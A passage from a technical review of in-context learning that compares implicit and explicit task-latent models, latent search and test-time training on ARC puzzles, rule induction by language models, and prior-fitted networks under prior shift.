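| Sentence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| z scrambled by an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

When the description consisted of examples, a linear readout could not recover the latent z from the input but recovered most of it from the third layer. The network had inferred z, represented it in a simple form and used it correctly on new combinations, although nothing in its architecture encouraged this.

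Redhardt and colleagues also proved that an MLP can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of units that grows linearly with the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially many. Their proof builds multiplication out of squares, using the same identity as the 16-unit network described earlier, so it holds only for inputs within a fixed range. Combination shift meets this condition because the inputs and module weights stay within their training ranges and only their pairing is new. A network can therefore be reliable on new combinations and still fail on large queries.

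The result depended on several conditions:

- **Enough training tasks.** Generalisation improved with the number of tasks in training, although the number needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.
- **Enough capacity.** Larger networks did better under every description, and the scrambled descriptions and the examples needed more capacity than z itself.
- **Compositional and connected support.** Leaving out a module, or splitting the modules into two groups that never met, lowered the scores.
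- **No rare modules.** Having a few very common modules did no harm, but having a few that hardly ever occurred did.

Disconnected support, the third condition, hurt the MLPs, as it had hurt the hypernetwork transformer but not the standard one. We would expect this if the MLPs had found the modular solution themselves.

The standard transformer of Kobayashi and colleagues may have failed because its training tasks had too little variety. It was trained on 12 pairs of modules, whereas the experiment by Redhardt and colleagues had hundreds of possible sets of three. Network size is a less likely explanation, because Kobayashi and colleagues tried up to six layers and a width of 256, and chose two layers and a width of 128 because those settings did best on held-out pairs. The comparison between the experiments isn't clean, however. Redhardt and colleagues also trained a transformer, which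 needed fewer training tasks than the MLPs, but they gave it z directly. That run tested whether a transformer can execute a new combination, not whether it can also infer one from examples at this scale.

Experiments on images also suggest that variety in the training data matters. *COGITAO* (2025) tested the scaling claim on visual puzzles by enlarging two kinds of transformer from 1 million to 25 million parameters, with the training set fixed at 100,000 samples, and found no significant improvement on unseen combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers to recognise pairs of properties such as colour and shape. Training on more varied pairs improved performance on new pairs, but adding more images of the same pairs did not. With enough variety, the networks came to represent each image as the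 sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. The vector for an unseen red circle can then be calculated from familiar pairs, as red square − blue square + blue circle. Uselis and colleagues proved that when features add up in this way, observing each property value in two combinations is enough to generalise to all the others.

Transformers can also handle new combinations when they have to infer the parts from examples. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer transformers on the function b^(a^x) mod 59, where the pair (a, b) is the task latent. a and b each have 28 eligible values, and the models trained on 80% of the pairs. They reached high accuracy on the remaining pairs without any separate latent. A linear readout could not recover the intermediate values well from a model that had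 seen only examples of the full function in each context. It succeeded with a model whose contexts first showed separate examples of aˣ and bˣ, and this model could often answer the first question about the combined function before seeing any examples of it. The model failed if those preliminary examples used the wrong a and b, so it was combining the parts it had inferred. Ordering the examples this way achieved some of what Kobayashi and colleagues sought to achieve through the architecture.

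In language models, training on combinations seems to matter more than knowing the parts. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and tested it on tasks that combine two primitive operations. The model solved none of the tasks in 64 attempts each when its training included no combined examples, and 33.6% when it included 250. The successes covered 139 of 427 pairs of operations, too many to be explained by simple memorisation of pairs, but the model still solved no tasks with certain outer operations, such as cropping.

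### Executing a task that is already known

None of these experiments fully shows whether a model fails at inferring the combination or at carrying it out. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) removed this doubt by telling the model which functions to combine. They gave small transformers the names of several functions, in order, followed by a string of letters, and trained them to output the result of applying the functions in turn. The list of names is a perfect task latent. They then tested the transformers on new sequences of familiar functions.

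In the first dataset, the functions were six random letter substitutions. If one turns a into q and the next turns q into d, applying both in order turns a into d. The models learned their training sequences of functions perfectly and were at least 90% accurate on new strings, but they scored zero on new sequences of every length from two to six functions. They failed even at length six, where training included 576 of the 720 possible orders.

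Adding a seventh function that leaves the string unchanged raised the score to nearly 100%. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to composition equivalence, where two different sequences of functions have the same overall effect. "Substitute, do nothing, substitute again" is equivalent to "substitute, substitute again, do nothing", so a model that has learned one can answer the other without composing anything. Ordinary functions have equivalences too. Finding a string's most common letter leaves only one letter, so sorting the string before or after that step gives the same result.

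They then measured the effect in a second dataset, with six common string operations such as sorting and extracting vowels. They grouped equivalent sequences into classes and varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training:

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy on new sequences |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

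The definition of "equivalent" here is very broad, since two sequences counted as equivalent if their outputs matched on just 1% of strings. When Pruthi and colleagues required a 95% match instead, accuracy was 84% even with no officially shared classes. They interpret this as leakage from weaker equivalences that the stricter rule missed. That is plausible, but it also means that the models did not need an exact duplicate in training, because sequences that behaved similarly some of the time were enough. The near-zero scores apply to functions that overlap with almost nothing in the training set.

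Models that wrote out the string after each function did far better, with near-perfect scores on the new sequences of substitutions. Their accuracy depended on a different property, module coverage, which is how closely each function's positions and neighbours in the test sequences match those in training. If a function rarely came first in training but often did in the test, accuracy fell, both for these models and for those that output only the final answer. Module coverage is a graded version of connected support, which is a minimum requirement.

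Equivalence also matters beyond tiny networks. Gemma 3 1B, a small open language model, showed the same pattern after fine-tuning. Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs. Its accuracy on a program rose substantially if the training set included other programs that computed the same function, and only slightly otherwise.

The models that scored zero already had the correct latent, so a better encoder could not have helped them. Writing out intermediate strings helped because it changed the execution, turning one unfamiliar function into a series of familiar ones. This made the model's computation follow the steps that produced the answer, as the hypernetwork did for sums of modules.

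Yet the MLPs of Redhardt and colleagues also received the latent directly, and they executed new combinations almost perfectly in a single pass. The kind of combination probably explains the difference. A new sum of three modules shares two of them with many training tasks, so the new function may resemble functions the network already computes. A new order of random substitutions yields an essentially unrelated function, which agrees with any given training function on only about one letter in 26. The network must also finish each lookup before starting the next, and training on final answers does little to make it store each substitution in a form it can use at every step.

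## Searching for a better latent at test time

An encoder normally gets one attempt at the latent, and if its guess is poor, so is every prediction that follows. But an explicit model can check the guess before using it, because the context contains examples with known answers. The prediction function accepts any latent, so it can answer the context's own inputs with a candidate z. The log probability it gives to the correct labels is the candidate's score:

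S(z) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

If the score is low, the model can search for a better z while its weights stay fixed. This search doesn't need a network trained to propose the updates, unlike the learned iterative refinement of Mittal and colleagues.

In the regression through the origin, improving the slope on this score in small steps amounts to the gradient descent described earlier. The search ends at the least-squares slope of 8/5 whatever the encoder's first guess, rather than at the exact posterior mean of 4/3, because the score leaves out the prior. The search can therefore improve a first guess that is far from the posterior mean, but it can also worsen one that is already close.

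Searching for a better latent also can't fix the prediction function. Under query shift, the context inputs stay in the ordinary range, so a score computed from them would not show that the function fails on large queries.

### The Latent Program Network

Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, designed a model around this kind of search. Their Latent Program Network (LPN) solves puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a transformation, and the latent z stands for the program that carries it out. The network answers a query in three steps:

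1. **Guess.** A transformer encoder reads each example separately and outputs a normal distribution over z. The average of the latents from all the examples is the starting point, z₀.
2. **Search.** Gradient ascent improves the latent, with zₖ = zₖ₋₁ + α∇S(zₖ₋₁), where α is the step size. The network keeps the best latent it finds along the way, which may not be the last one.
3. **Decode.** A second transformer receives the query and the chosen latent, and writes the output grid cell by cell.

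The first step averages over the examples, as a conditional neural process does, and can lose detail in the same way. But the search uses the individual examples, so it can recover some of that detail.

Training must stop the encoder from simply copying the answer into z. Neural processes show the encoder the target labels during training and penalise it for using them. LPN withholds the label instead. For each example i, the network computes a latent zᵢ′ from all the other examples and then has to predict yᵢ from xᵢ and zᵢ′. The leave-one-out loss is

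L = Σᵢ [ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, zᵢ′) + β KL( q(z | xᵢ, yᵢ) ‖ N(0, I) ) ]

The second term, with a small weight β, keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal, so the latents stay in one region. Macfarlane and Bonnet could also include a few search steps when computing zᵢ′, which trains the decoder on the kind of latents the search will later produce.

### Changing the weights instead

An implicit model can be tested on the context by having it predict each example's label from the other examples, but it has no z to improve, so the only way to reduce the errors is to change its weights. Test-time training does this by taking gradient steps on the context of each new task before the model answers the query. This changes far more numbers than a latent search does, and each task needs its own copy of the changed weights.

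Macfarlane and Bonnet compared the two methods on a simple puzzle, the pattern task. The input is a black 10 × 10 grid with one blue pixel, and the output has a 4 × 4 pattern pasted where the pixel was. The pattern is the task latent. Training patterns were half black and half coloured, while the hardest test used patterns without any black cells. The networks had only about a million parameters, and the latent had 32 numbers. Accuracy on the hardest test was:

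| Model | No adaptation | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit model with test-time training | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| LPN, trained without search | 0.3% | 18.8% | 41.1% |
| LPN, trained with one search step | 0.0% | 59.9% | 88.0% |

The encoder's guess was almost useless on these patterns, so nearly all of the 88.0% came from the search. The search needed the gradient, as a related experiment showed on patterns like those in training. There, 100 gradient steps raised accuracy from 8.6% to 99.5%, while drawing 250 latents from the encoder's distribution and keeping the best reached 10.2%.

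However, the comparison overstates the advantage of latent search, because the implicit model was weak even on familiar patterns, where it solved only 15.3% of tasks. Its problem was partly the number of examples. A version trained on contexts of 11 examples scored 94.1% with 11, but almost zero with 7 or 15. Macfarlane and Bonnet also chose the learning rates of both methods using patterns from the hardest test, so the 88.0% is somewhat optimistic.

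A second task gives a fairer comparison. Each rule transformed a sequence of digits in three to five stages. The implicit model was 78% accurate without adaptation, but ten steps of test-time training lowered this to 73%, and 100 steps lowered it to 12%. LPN started at 71%, rose to 86% after ten steps and fell to 82% after 100. Latent search still did better, but by a much smaller margin than on the first task.

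### Results on ARC

The larger test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that the researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar rules. LPN had 178 million parameters and a latent of 256 numbers for this test. It trained from scratch on generated variants of the public training puzzles and then attempted the separate evaluation puzzles, with two guesses for each. The table shows the share it solved as the computation per puzzle increased:

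| Operations per puzzle | LPN with latent search | Implicit model with test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹¹ | 7.75% | 5.85% |
| 2 × 10¹² | 10.25% | 7.35% |
| 2 × 10¹³ | 15.25% | 13.50% |
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 15.50% | 16.00% |
| 2 × 10¹⁵ | 15.50% | 15.25% |

Search doubled LPN's score. It also made better use of a small compute budget than the other method did, but this advantage disappeared at high compute. The two methods solved partly different puzzles, and at 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, 22% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them.

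These scores are now out of date. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 88% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles soon after the 2024 competition. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since moved on to ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to work out an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports that this 2026 model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. LPN was tiny by comparison and learned only from the puzzles, so it is of interest for its mechanism.

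A more recent experiment suggests that LPN matched test-time training partly because the test-time training baseline was weak. In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) studied Vision ARC, an image model with 18 million parameters. For each training puzzle, the model stores a task embedding, which is a vector of 512 numbers. It has no encoder, so for a new puzzle it starts from a random embedding and normally trains the embedding and the weights together.

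Deliège and colleagues found that the embedding then often stayed close to its random starting point, and that freezing it there hardly reduced accuracy. The weights had absorbed the task, and the latent was close to an empty label. They therefore tried training the embedding alone, with the weights frozen, and then training the weights with the new embedding frozen. With one guess per puzzle on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, the results were:

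- embedding alone: 13.0%
- embedding and weights together: 48.8%
- embedding first, then weights: 49.5%

With two guesses, as in LPN's test, the embedding alone solved 17.2%, close to LPN's 15.5%. Test-time training of the whole model solved 53.8%, over three times as much as LPN's rival. Latent search can therefore solve a useful share of new puzzles by changing very few numbers, but changing the weights can solve far more when the model and training procedure suit it. Starting weight training from a good latent also helps. This two-step procedure gained less than a percentage point on ARC-AGI-1, but raised the score from 23.8% to 28.1% on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles grouped by concept.

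### Latents written as programs

A latent can also be text. If it is a computer program, an interpreter can run it exactly, which makes the system a parametric model with a very flexible formula. The program's score on the context is simply whether it reproduces all the examples.

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared inferring a program first (*induction*) with predicting the output grid directly (*transduction*) on ARC-AGI-1. Both models started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained on the same synthetic puzzles, which a language model had created by recombining 100 to 160 human-written programs. The inductive model sampled thousands of Python programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples.

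The two models solved similar numbers of puzzles, but mostly different ones. Retraining with different random starting weights gave nearly the same split, so it wasn't due to chance. Programs did better at counting and at rules that combine several ideas, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements that are hard to define in code, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical.

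Li and colleagues found the result surprising because, with unlimited training data, the two approaches should converge on the same answers, as the slope and kernel routes did in the linear regression. Limited training evidently leaves each with its own kind of error, which makes a combination valuable. Their combined system used a program if any fitted the examples, and otherwise fell back on direct prediction:

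| System | Evaluation puzzles solved with two guesses |
|---|---|
| Programs, 20,000 samples and a majority vote | 38.0% |
| Direct prediction | 29.1% |
| Direct prediction, with test-time training and reranking | 43.0% |
| Both combined | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |

The 2024 competition showed the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best entries using only one approach scored around 40%, and that all the top scores came from combining both approaches.

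Program search needs a lot of compute. When Li and colleagues cut their system down to fit the competition's hardware, with fewer than 400 programs per puzzle, program search solved only 4% of the private test puzzles, compared with 18% for direct prediction.

### Rules written as sentences

Language models can also write the latent as a sentence, which suits rules that are hard to express as a program. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) separates three abilities: following a stated rule (the prediction function), predicting from examples (the implicit model), and inferring a rule from examples (the encoder). A language model may be good at one and poor at another.

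In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose rules, tested them on the examples with a separate interpreter, and returned the errors to GPT-4 for revision. In one of their datasets, 14 examples define a small invented language of commands. The search found rules that gave the correct answer to every test item in up to 95% of these tasks, whereas GPT-4 never got a whole task right when it answered directly. But when GPT-4 had to apply its own rules in place of the interpreter, the share of fully correct tasks fell from more than 80% to almost zero, so it worked well as an encoder but poorly as a prediction function.

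Beger and colleagues found a milder form of the same failure in three reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They asked each model for a rule and an output grid on 480 ConceptARC test items, and had people judge the rules. When o3 received the grids as images and could run Python code, it stated the intended rule in 40.0% of cases but produced the right grid in only 29.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misread the size of the grid, so at least some of these errors came from misreading the images rather than misapplying the rule.

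When the same grids were presented as text, the discrepancy reversed. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, such as the numbers that happened to encode the colours. For people, the figure was about 7%, although around 19% of the human rules were missing or too unclear to judge. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, a model's grid followed from its stated rule, so the rules probably at least partly reflected how the models produced their grids.

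When the input is text, inferring a rule is often harder than applying it. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested language models on arithmetic with altered rules. GPT-4o-mini was 71.4% accurate when given the rule and no examples, but only 47.3% with 512 examples and no rule.

### When reasoning loses to a direct answer

Asking a model to write down its latent can make its answers less accurate. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 language models on nine datasets of puzzles with a definite rule, including ARC. They compared direct answers with chain of thought (CoT), in which the model writes out its reasoning first. Direct answers were more accurate by 5.1 percentage points on average, and the gap widened when they gave the models more examples.

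A language model using chain of thought can still see the examples when it writes its answer, so it isn't a true explicit model. It samples a written rule z and then predicts from p(y | x, z, D), whereas an explicit model would use p(y | x, z). A wrong rule can mislead the model, but the model can also ignore the rule and answer from the examples. Zheng and colleagues found signs of this on the invented command language, where models both inferred the right rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet 16.7% of their answers after reasoning were right.

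Part of the loss came from the distance between the examples and the answer, not from the rules. Accuracy generally fell when the models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, which added similar distance. Moving the written reasoning before the examples recovered much of the loss, but direct answers remained better, presumably because the rules were poor.

Reasoning models did little better at the time. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave the best direct answers, averaged 28.4% at a fraction of the cost. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models were also worse than non-reasoning models at inferring hidden special rules in four games.

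### What still holds for the reasoning models of 2026

The claim that reasoning harms rule inference no longer holds in general. Direct answers used to beat reasoning on ARC, among other datasets, but reasoning models have since far surpassed the direct predictors of 2024 on ARC-style puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also show that a reasoning model can discover how an unfamiliar environment works. These results don't show that reasoning helps on every dataset Zheng and colleagues used, and a new comparison is difficult because many reasoning models have no option to turn reasoning off.

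Unreliable rules have been a more persistent problem, at least in smaller models. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open models on 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test inputs. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the individual inputs right, compared with 10.5% for the older Qwen3-32B. But every model got all ten inputs right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

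A solver that either applied the right rule perfectly or failed completely would have scored the same on single inputs as on complete puzzles. If successes were scattered at random, 63.5% accuracy on single inputs would mean solving only about 1% of complete puzzles. The actual result lies between these extremes, which suggests that the models often had a partly correct rule or applied a correct one unreliably. The scores don't distinguish between these two explanations. Mondorf and colleagues left out the largest commercial models, so the scores are also weak evidence of how those models would perform.

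Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated the mismatch between predicting and stating a rule by training a model on both abilities, so the mismatch looks more like a gap in training than a permanent limit. It remains unclear how often the strongest models of 2026 reach right answers through unintended rules, because the human judgements of Beger and colleagues cover models from 2025 and a high score alone doesn't show whether a model used the intended rule.

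Some recent systems rely on a model's written rule only after it passes a test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes an agent called Retrodict, which must show that a proposed rule reproduces the game's recorded history before it makes any moves based on that rule. Another agent, Tycho, can request a program that simulates the game, look for observations that contradict it, and use it to plan. Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. Like LPN, these agents score a latent on known data, but a general language model proposes the candidates.

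### Wrong rules that fit the examples

A rule can score perfectly on the context examples and still be wrong. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, with ties broken by colour number, and removing the first two. Its rule worked on every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. More search would not have exposed the mistake, because the score was already perfect.

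In Li and colleagues' experiments, about 9% of the programs that reproduced the examples gave a wrong answer to the query. Roughly half of these errors were on puzzles where most of the programs that fit the examples were right, so a majority vote could correct them. Like the posterior predictive distribution, the vote draws on more than one latent, whereas LPN uses only its single best latent. Further examples can also help by eliminating wrong candidates. An LPN trained to infer each pattern from a single example improved from 89.8% to 96.3% as the number of test examples rose from 1 to 19.

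Repeatedly revising a rule against the same few examples risks overfitting. On the invented command language, Qiu and colleagues got slightly worse results with five candidate rules per round than with one. They suggest that the search may have chosen rules that matched the examples closely but generalised less well.

### Getting stuck

Gradient ascent can stop at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score although a much better latent exists elsewhere. If z sets the frequency of a wave, a slightly different frequency may fit one example better and the rest worse, even if a distant frequency would fit them all. Macfarlane and Bonnet mapped the score over a two-dimensional latent space and found local optima from which the search never reached a good solution. Starting from the encoder's guess worked much better than starting from random latents, so the encoder is useful even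 when its guess is wrong.

The obvious remedy for a bad starting point is to try several. Deliège and colleagues ran embedding search on ARC-AGI-1 from eight random starting points instead of one and kept the embedding that best fitted the examples. This raised the score from 13.0% to 14.8%. Training the weights as well gave 48.8%, so bad starting points were probably not the main obstacle.

### Rules that no latent can express

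The larger obstacle seems to be that many rules have no latent at all. Deliège and colleagues examined this with puzzles in which a single coloured cell moves by up to five columns and five rows, giving 121 possible rules. After training on some of the moves, the model could find embeddings for many new moves that lay between them, usually when training had included at least two moves with the same horizontal shift and two with the same vertical shift. It could not find embeddings for moves beyond the trained ones. A model that had learned to move a cell by one column and by three had no embedding that moved it by four, even when the researchers searched for one directly. They suspect the frozen network had never learned to add the two shifts.

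Test-time training can overcome this limit because it changes the prediction function as well. When Deliège and colleagues gave the same puzzles to the model trained on ARC, embedding search solved 11.6% of them and training the weights solved all of them, but with weight training the new rule is no longer stored in a small vector with a stable meaning.

Searching over written programs is similarly limited when the language is restricted. Ouellette (2024), in *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI*, used a neural network to guide a search through programs built from a fixed set of operations. He assumed that this set contained everything the test puzzles required, and enlarged it from 74 operations to 98 over three versions, adding ways to detect and filter objects. A puzzle that needs a missing operation may have no solution in the language, however long the search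 runs. Python can express any computable rule, but this makes the search space vastly larger.

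## When the assumed prior is wrong

Searching for a latent cannot help if no latent expresses the right rule. Even when a model can express the rule, it can still fail because tasks of that kind were rare or absent in its training. This problem, called prior shift, can affect every design, since each one learns or assumes a distribution of tasks before it receives any context.

### Where each design keeps its prior

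An implicit model learns its prior from the training tasks and stores it in the same weights that make its predictions, so those predictions suit tasks of the same kind. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, point out that users cannot change this prior without retraining or fine-tuning the network.

In an explicit model, the training tasks affect both the encoder and the prediction function. The encoder learns which latents are likely, and the prediction function is trained only on latents that occurred in training. If the encoder outputs a distribution over latents rather than a single vector, that distribution also reflects the prior. A parametric model gets its prior from the simulator that generated its training data, or from a formula in its training loss.

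A distribution over latents allows a correction that a bare prediction does not. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so someone who knows the old prior can divide it out and multiply in a new one:

p_new(z | D) ∝ p_old(z | D) · p_new(z) / p_old(z)

This correction works only if the encoder outputs an accurate posterior that gives some probability to the latents that matter under the new prior. A neural process's encoder may not output a true posterior, and its latents have no stated prior to divide out, so in practice the correction is mainly an option for parametric models.

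### A wrong prior and a wrong likelihood

The likelihood p(y | x, z) describes how a known task produces answers. When only the prior is wrong, some value of z still describes the task correctly, and exact inference can find it as long as the prior gave it some probability. But no value of z is correct if the likelihood is wrong.

Take the regression through the origin again, with prior N(0, 1) and unit noise. The true weight is 8, every example has x = 1, and the labels happen to contain no noise, so each is exactly 8. After n examples the posterior mean is 8n/(n + 1) and the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1):

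| Examples | Estimated weight | Posterior standard deviation | Error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.71 | 5.7 |
| 9 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 2.5 |
| 99 | 7.92 | 0.10 | 0.8 |

At first the model is wrong and far too confident, but the examples later outweigh the prior. With the prior N(8, 1), the estimate would be 8 from the first example. The division formula gives the same result by turning the one-example posterior N(4, 1/2) into N(8, 1/2).

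Now suppose the likelihood is wrong. The data follow y = x² plus unit noise, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the model still assumes a line through the origin. As examples accumulate, the estimated slope approaches 3/4 and its variance approaches zero, so the posterior concentrates on a line that predicts 2.25 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. Mittal, Bengio and colleagues (2025) note in *In-Context Parametric Inference* that the theorems showing that posteriors converge to the true parameters assume that the model class contains the true model.

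### Why more data may not rescue a trained network

The formula recovers from a wrong prior because it holds for any labels, but a trained network has learned to match it only on contexts like those in training. With weights from N(0, 1) and unit noise, a label of 8 or more at x = 1 occurs about once in 130 million examples. The average of 99 labels at x = 1 is 8 or more in fewer than one in a trillion contexts. Extra examples therefore provide more evidence about the task but also make the context less like those the network was trained on.

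Suppose a network outputs the exact posterior mean, capped at 5. Weights above 5 almost never occur in training, so the cap barely affects the training loss. When the true weight is 8, the network outputs 4 after one example and 5 after either nine or 99.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions of ten inputs. The weight vectors all had length 1 and pointed within a certain angle of a fixed direction. When that angle was small, the transformers did well on new tasks within it and badly on tasks outside it, even though each context had 50 noiseless examples and ten are enough to determine the weights exactly.

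Exact Bayesian inference would fail here too, because its prior gives zero probability to every direction outside the range. It can at best choose the nearest direction inside the range. Once the training angle reached 45°, the networks did better on distant tasks than the exact Bayesian predictor, so departing from exact inference helped them there.

### How many tasks, and how different

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, had already found a similar departure by varying the number of training tasks. They drew a fixed set of weight vectors from a normal distribution, trained a transformer on regressions that used only those vectors, and tested it on regressions that used new ones. They compared its predictions with those of two exact Bayesian predictors. The first has a prior containing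 only the training tasks, so it predicts with a weighted average of their vectors. The second is ridge regression, whose prior is the whole normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The decisive threshold lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Additional training data from the same tasks moved the network towards the stored vectors below this threshold and towards ridge regression above it. A network above the threshold scores slightly worse on its training objective than it could, which allows it to solve new tasks.

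Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, while more or wider layers raised it. These results fit the idea that memorising the tasks competes with learning a general method, as it did in the Markov-chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition also occurs when the training tasks have more structure, and that where it occurs does not depend on the test tasks.

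Training on many tasks is not enough if the tasks are too similar. In Goddard and colleagues' experiments, the networks became accurate in every direction only when the training angle reached about 120°, or about 135° with noisy labels. They could then handle even tasks pointing almost directly away from the centre of the training range. With ten inputs, this involves less extrapolation than the angle suggests, because a range of 120° already covers about 94% of all directions. But the change came at about the same angle with three inputs, where that range covers only 75%. The number of layers did not affect this angle.

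With few examples, the specialised networks beat least squares on tasks from their own range, because a narrow prior helps more than a broad one when it is right.

Other work suggests that the shape of the training set matters as well as its size. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) describes diversity in terms of low-dimensional subspaces of tasks, and shows that this diversity can allow models to generalise to tasks with zero probability in training. However, Goddard and colleagues cite an experiment by Hill and others in which transformers failed on weight vectors at right angles to all those in training.

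### Prior-fitted networks

If varied training makes a network less dependent on a narrow prior, one strategy is to design a very broad prior and train on as many samples from it as possible. Müller and colleagues introduced prior-fitted networks (PFNs) for this purpose in 2022. Training follows the procedure from the first section, but with datasets instead of sequences. Each step draws a data-generating process from the prior, generates a dataset from it, and has the network predict some of the labels from the remaining examples.

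The best-known PFNs work on tables such as medical records or credit files. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates its training tables from structural causal models. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes a similar generator. It draws a random graph of variables without loops, computes each variable from its parents with a random linear, smooth or stepped function, and uses some of the variables as the table's columns and label. Half of the tables have missing cells, and the generator discards any table whose columns cannot predict the label.

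Networks trained on such artificial tables now outperform carefully tuned decision-tree ensembles on real ones. In September 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported first place on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. On 16 November, Neuralk-AI's Seldon, which has never trained on a real table, ranked fourth among 109 entries. The first TabPFN handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and the current one handles up to a million rows and 6,000 columns.

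These models are implicit, because each query row attends to the labelled rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a final classification step that applies the attention average discussed earlier to the class labels. The limits of that average do little harm in classification, because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 anyway.

How widely the method applies depends on the quality of the prior. *Survival In-Context* (2026) calls the prior "the central modeling assumption" of a PFN and builds a new one for survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that TabPFN's uncertainty estimates depend closely on the designed prior. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs tuned the prior towards wide tables, grouped rows and columns with many categories. The new model did better on such data than its predecessor,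 but it also had about four times as many parameters and a revised architecture, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the prior alone.

PFNs usually train on tables whose context and query rows come from the same process. Temporal tests break this assumption by taking queries from a later period, and grouped tests break it by taking them from a new group, such as another hospital or country. On BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes both, tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on temporal and grouped data. They also beat it on very large tables, and many of the temporal datasets are large. TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives in both kinds of test on datasets with up to 100,000 rows, so table size may explain much of its disadvantage.

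Designers can build drift into the prior. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a variant whose generator lets the causal model change over time. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested it on 14 datasets with various kinds of shift. The shift still lowered accuracy on every dataset where it had done so without the new prior, and the new prior made results worse on three datasets derived from images. A prior over one kind of drift evidently gives little protection against others.

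### Learned posteriors under a wrong model

In a parametric model, designers can separate the assumptions from the training data. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, trained encoders to output a whole distribution q(θ | D) over the parameters θ of a known model. They compared two training objectives:

- **Forward KL.** Draw θ from the prior, simulate a dataset D from it, and increase log q(θ | D). This requires the true θ, so every training dataset has to come from the simulator.
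- **Reverse KL.** Take any dataset D, draw θ from q(θ | D), and increase log p(D, θ) − log q(θ | D) on average. This is the evidence lower bound with a fixed likelihood. It needs no true θ, so real data can serve for training.

Under reverse KL, the prior and likelihood enter the objective through p(D, θ), and the training datasets can be chosen separately. An encoder can therefore train on the right kind of data even when the assumed model is wrong.

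The companion study, *In-Context Parametric Inference*, tested this with one-input regressions and added two estimators that output a single θ. One maximises the likelihood, and the other maximises the posterior probability. In one test, the assumed model was a line but the data came from a neural network. In the other, the assumed model was a small network but the data came from a Gaussian process. The table shows the squared error after training on data simulated from the assumed model, and after training on data of the same kind as the test data:

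| Estimator | Line: simulated data | Line: matching data | Network: simulated data | Network: matching data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution, forward KL | 1.69 | not possible | 0.563 | not possible |
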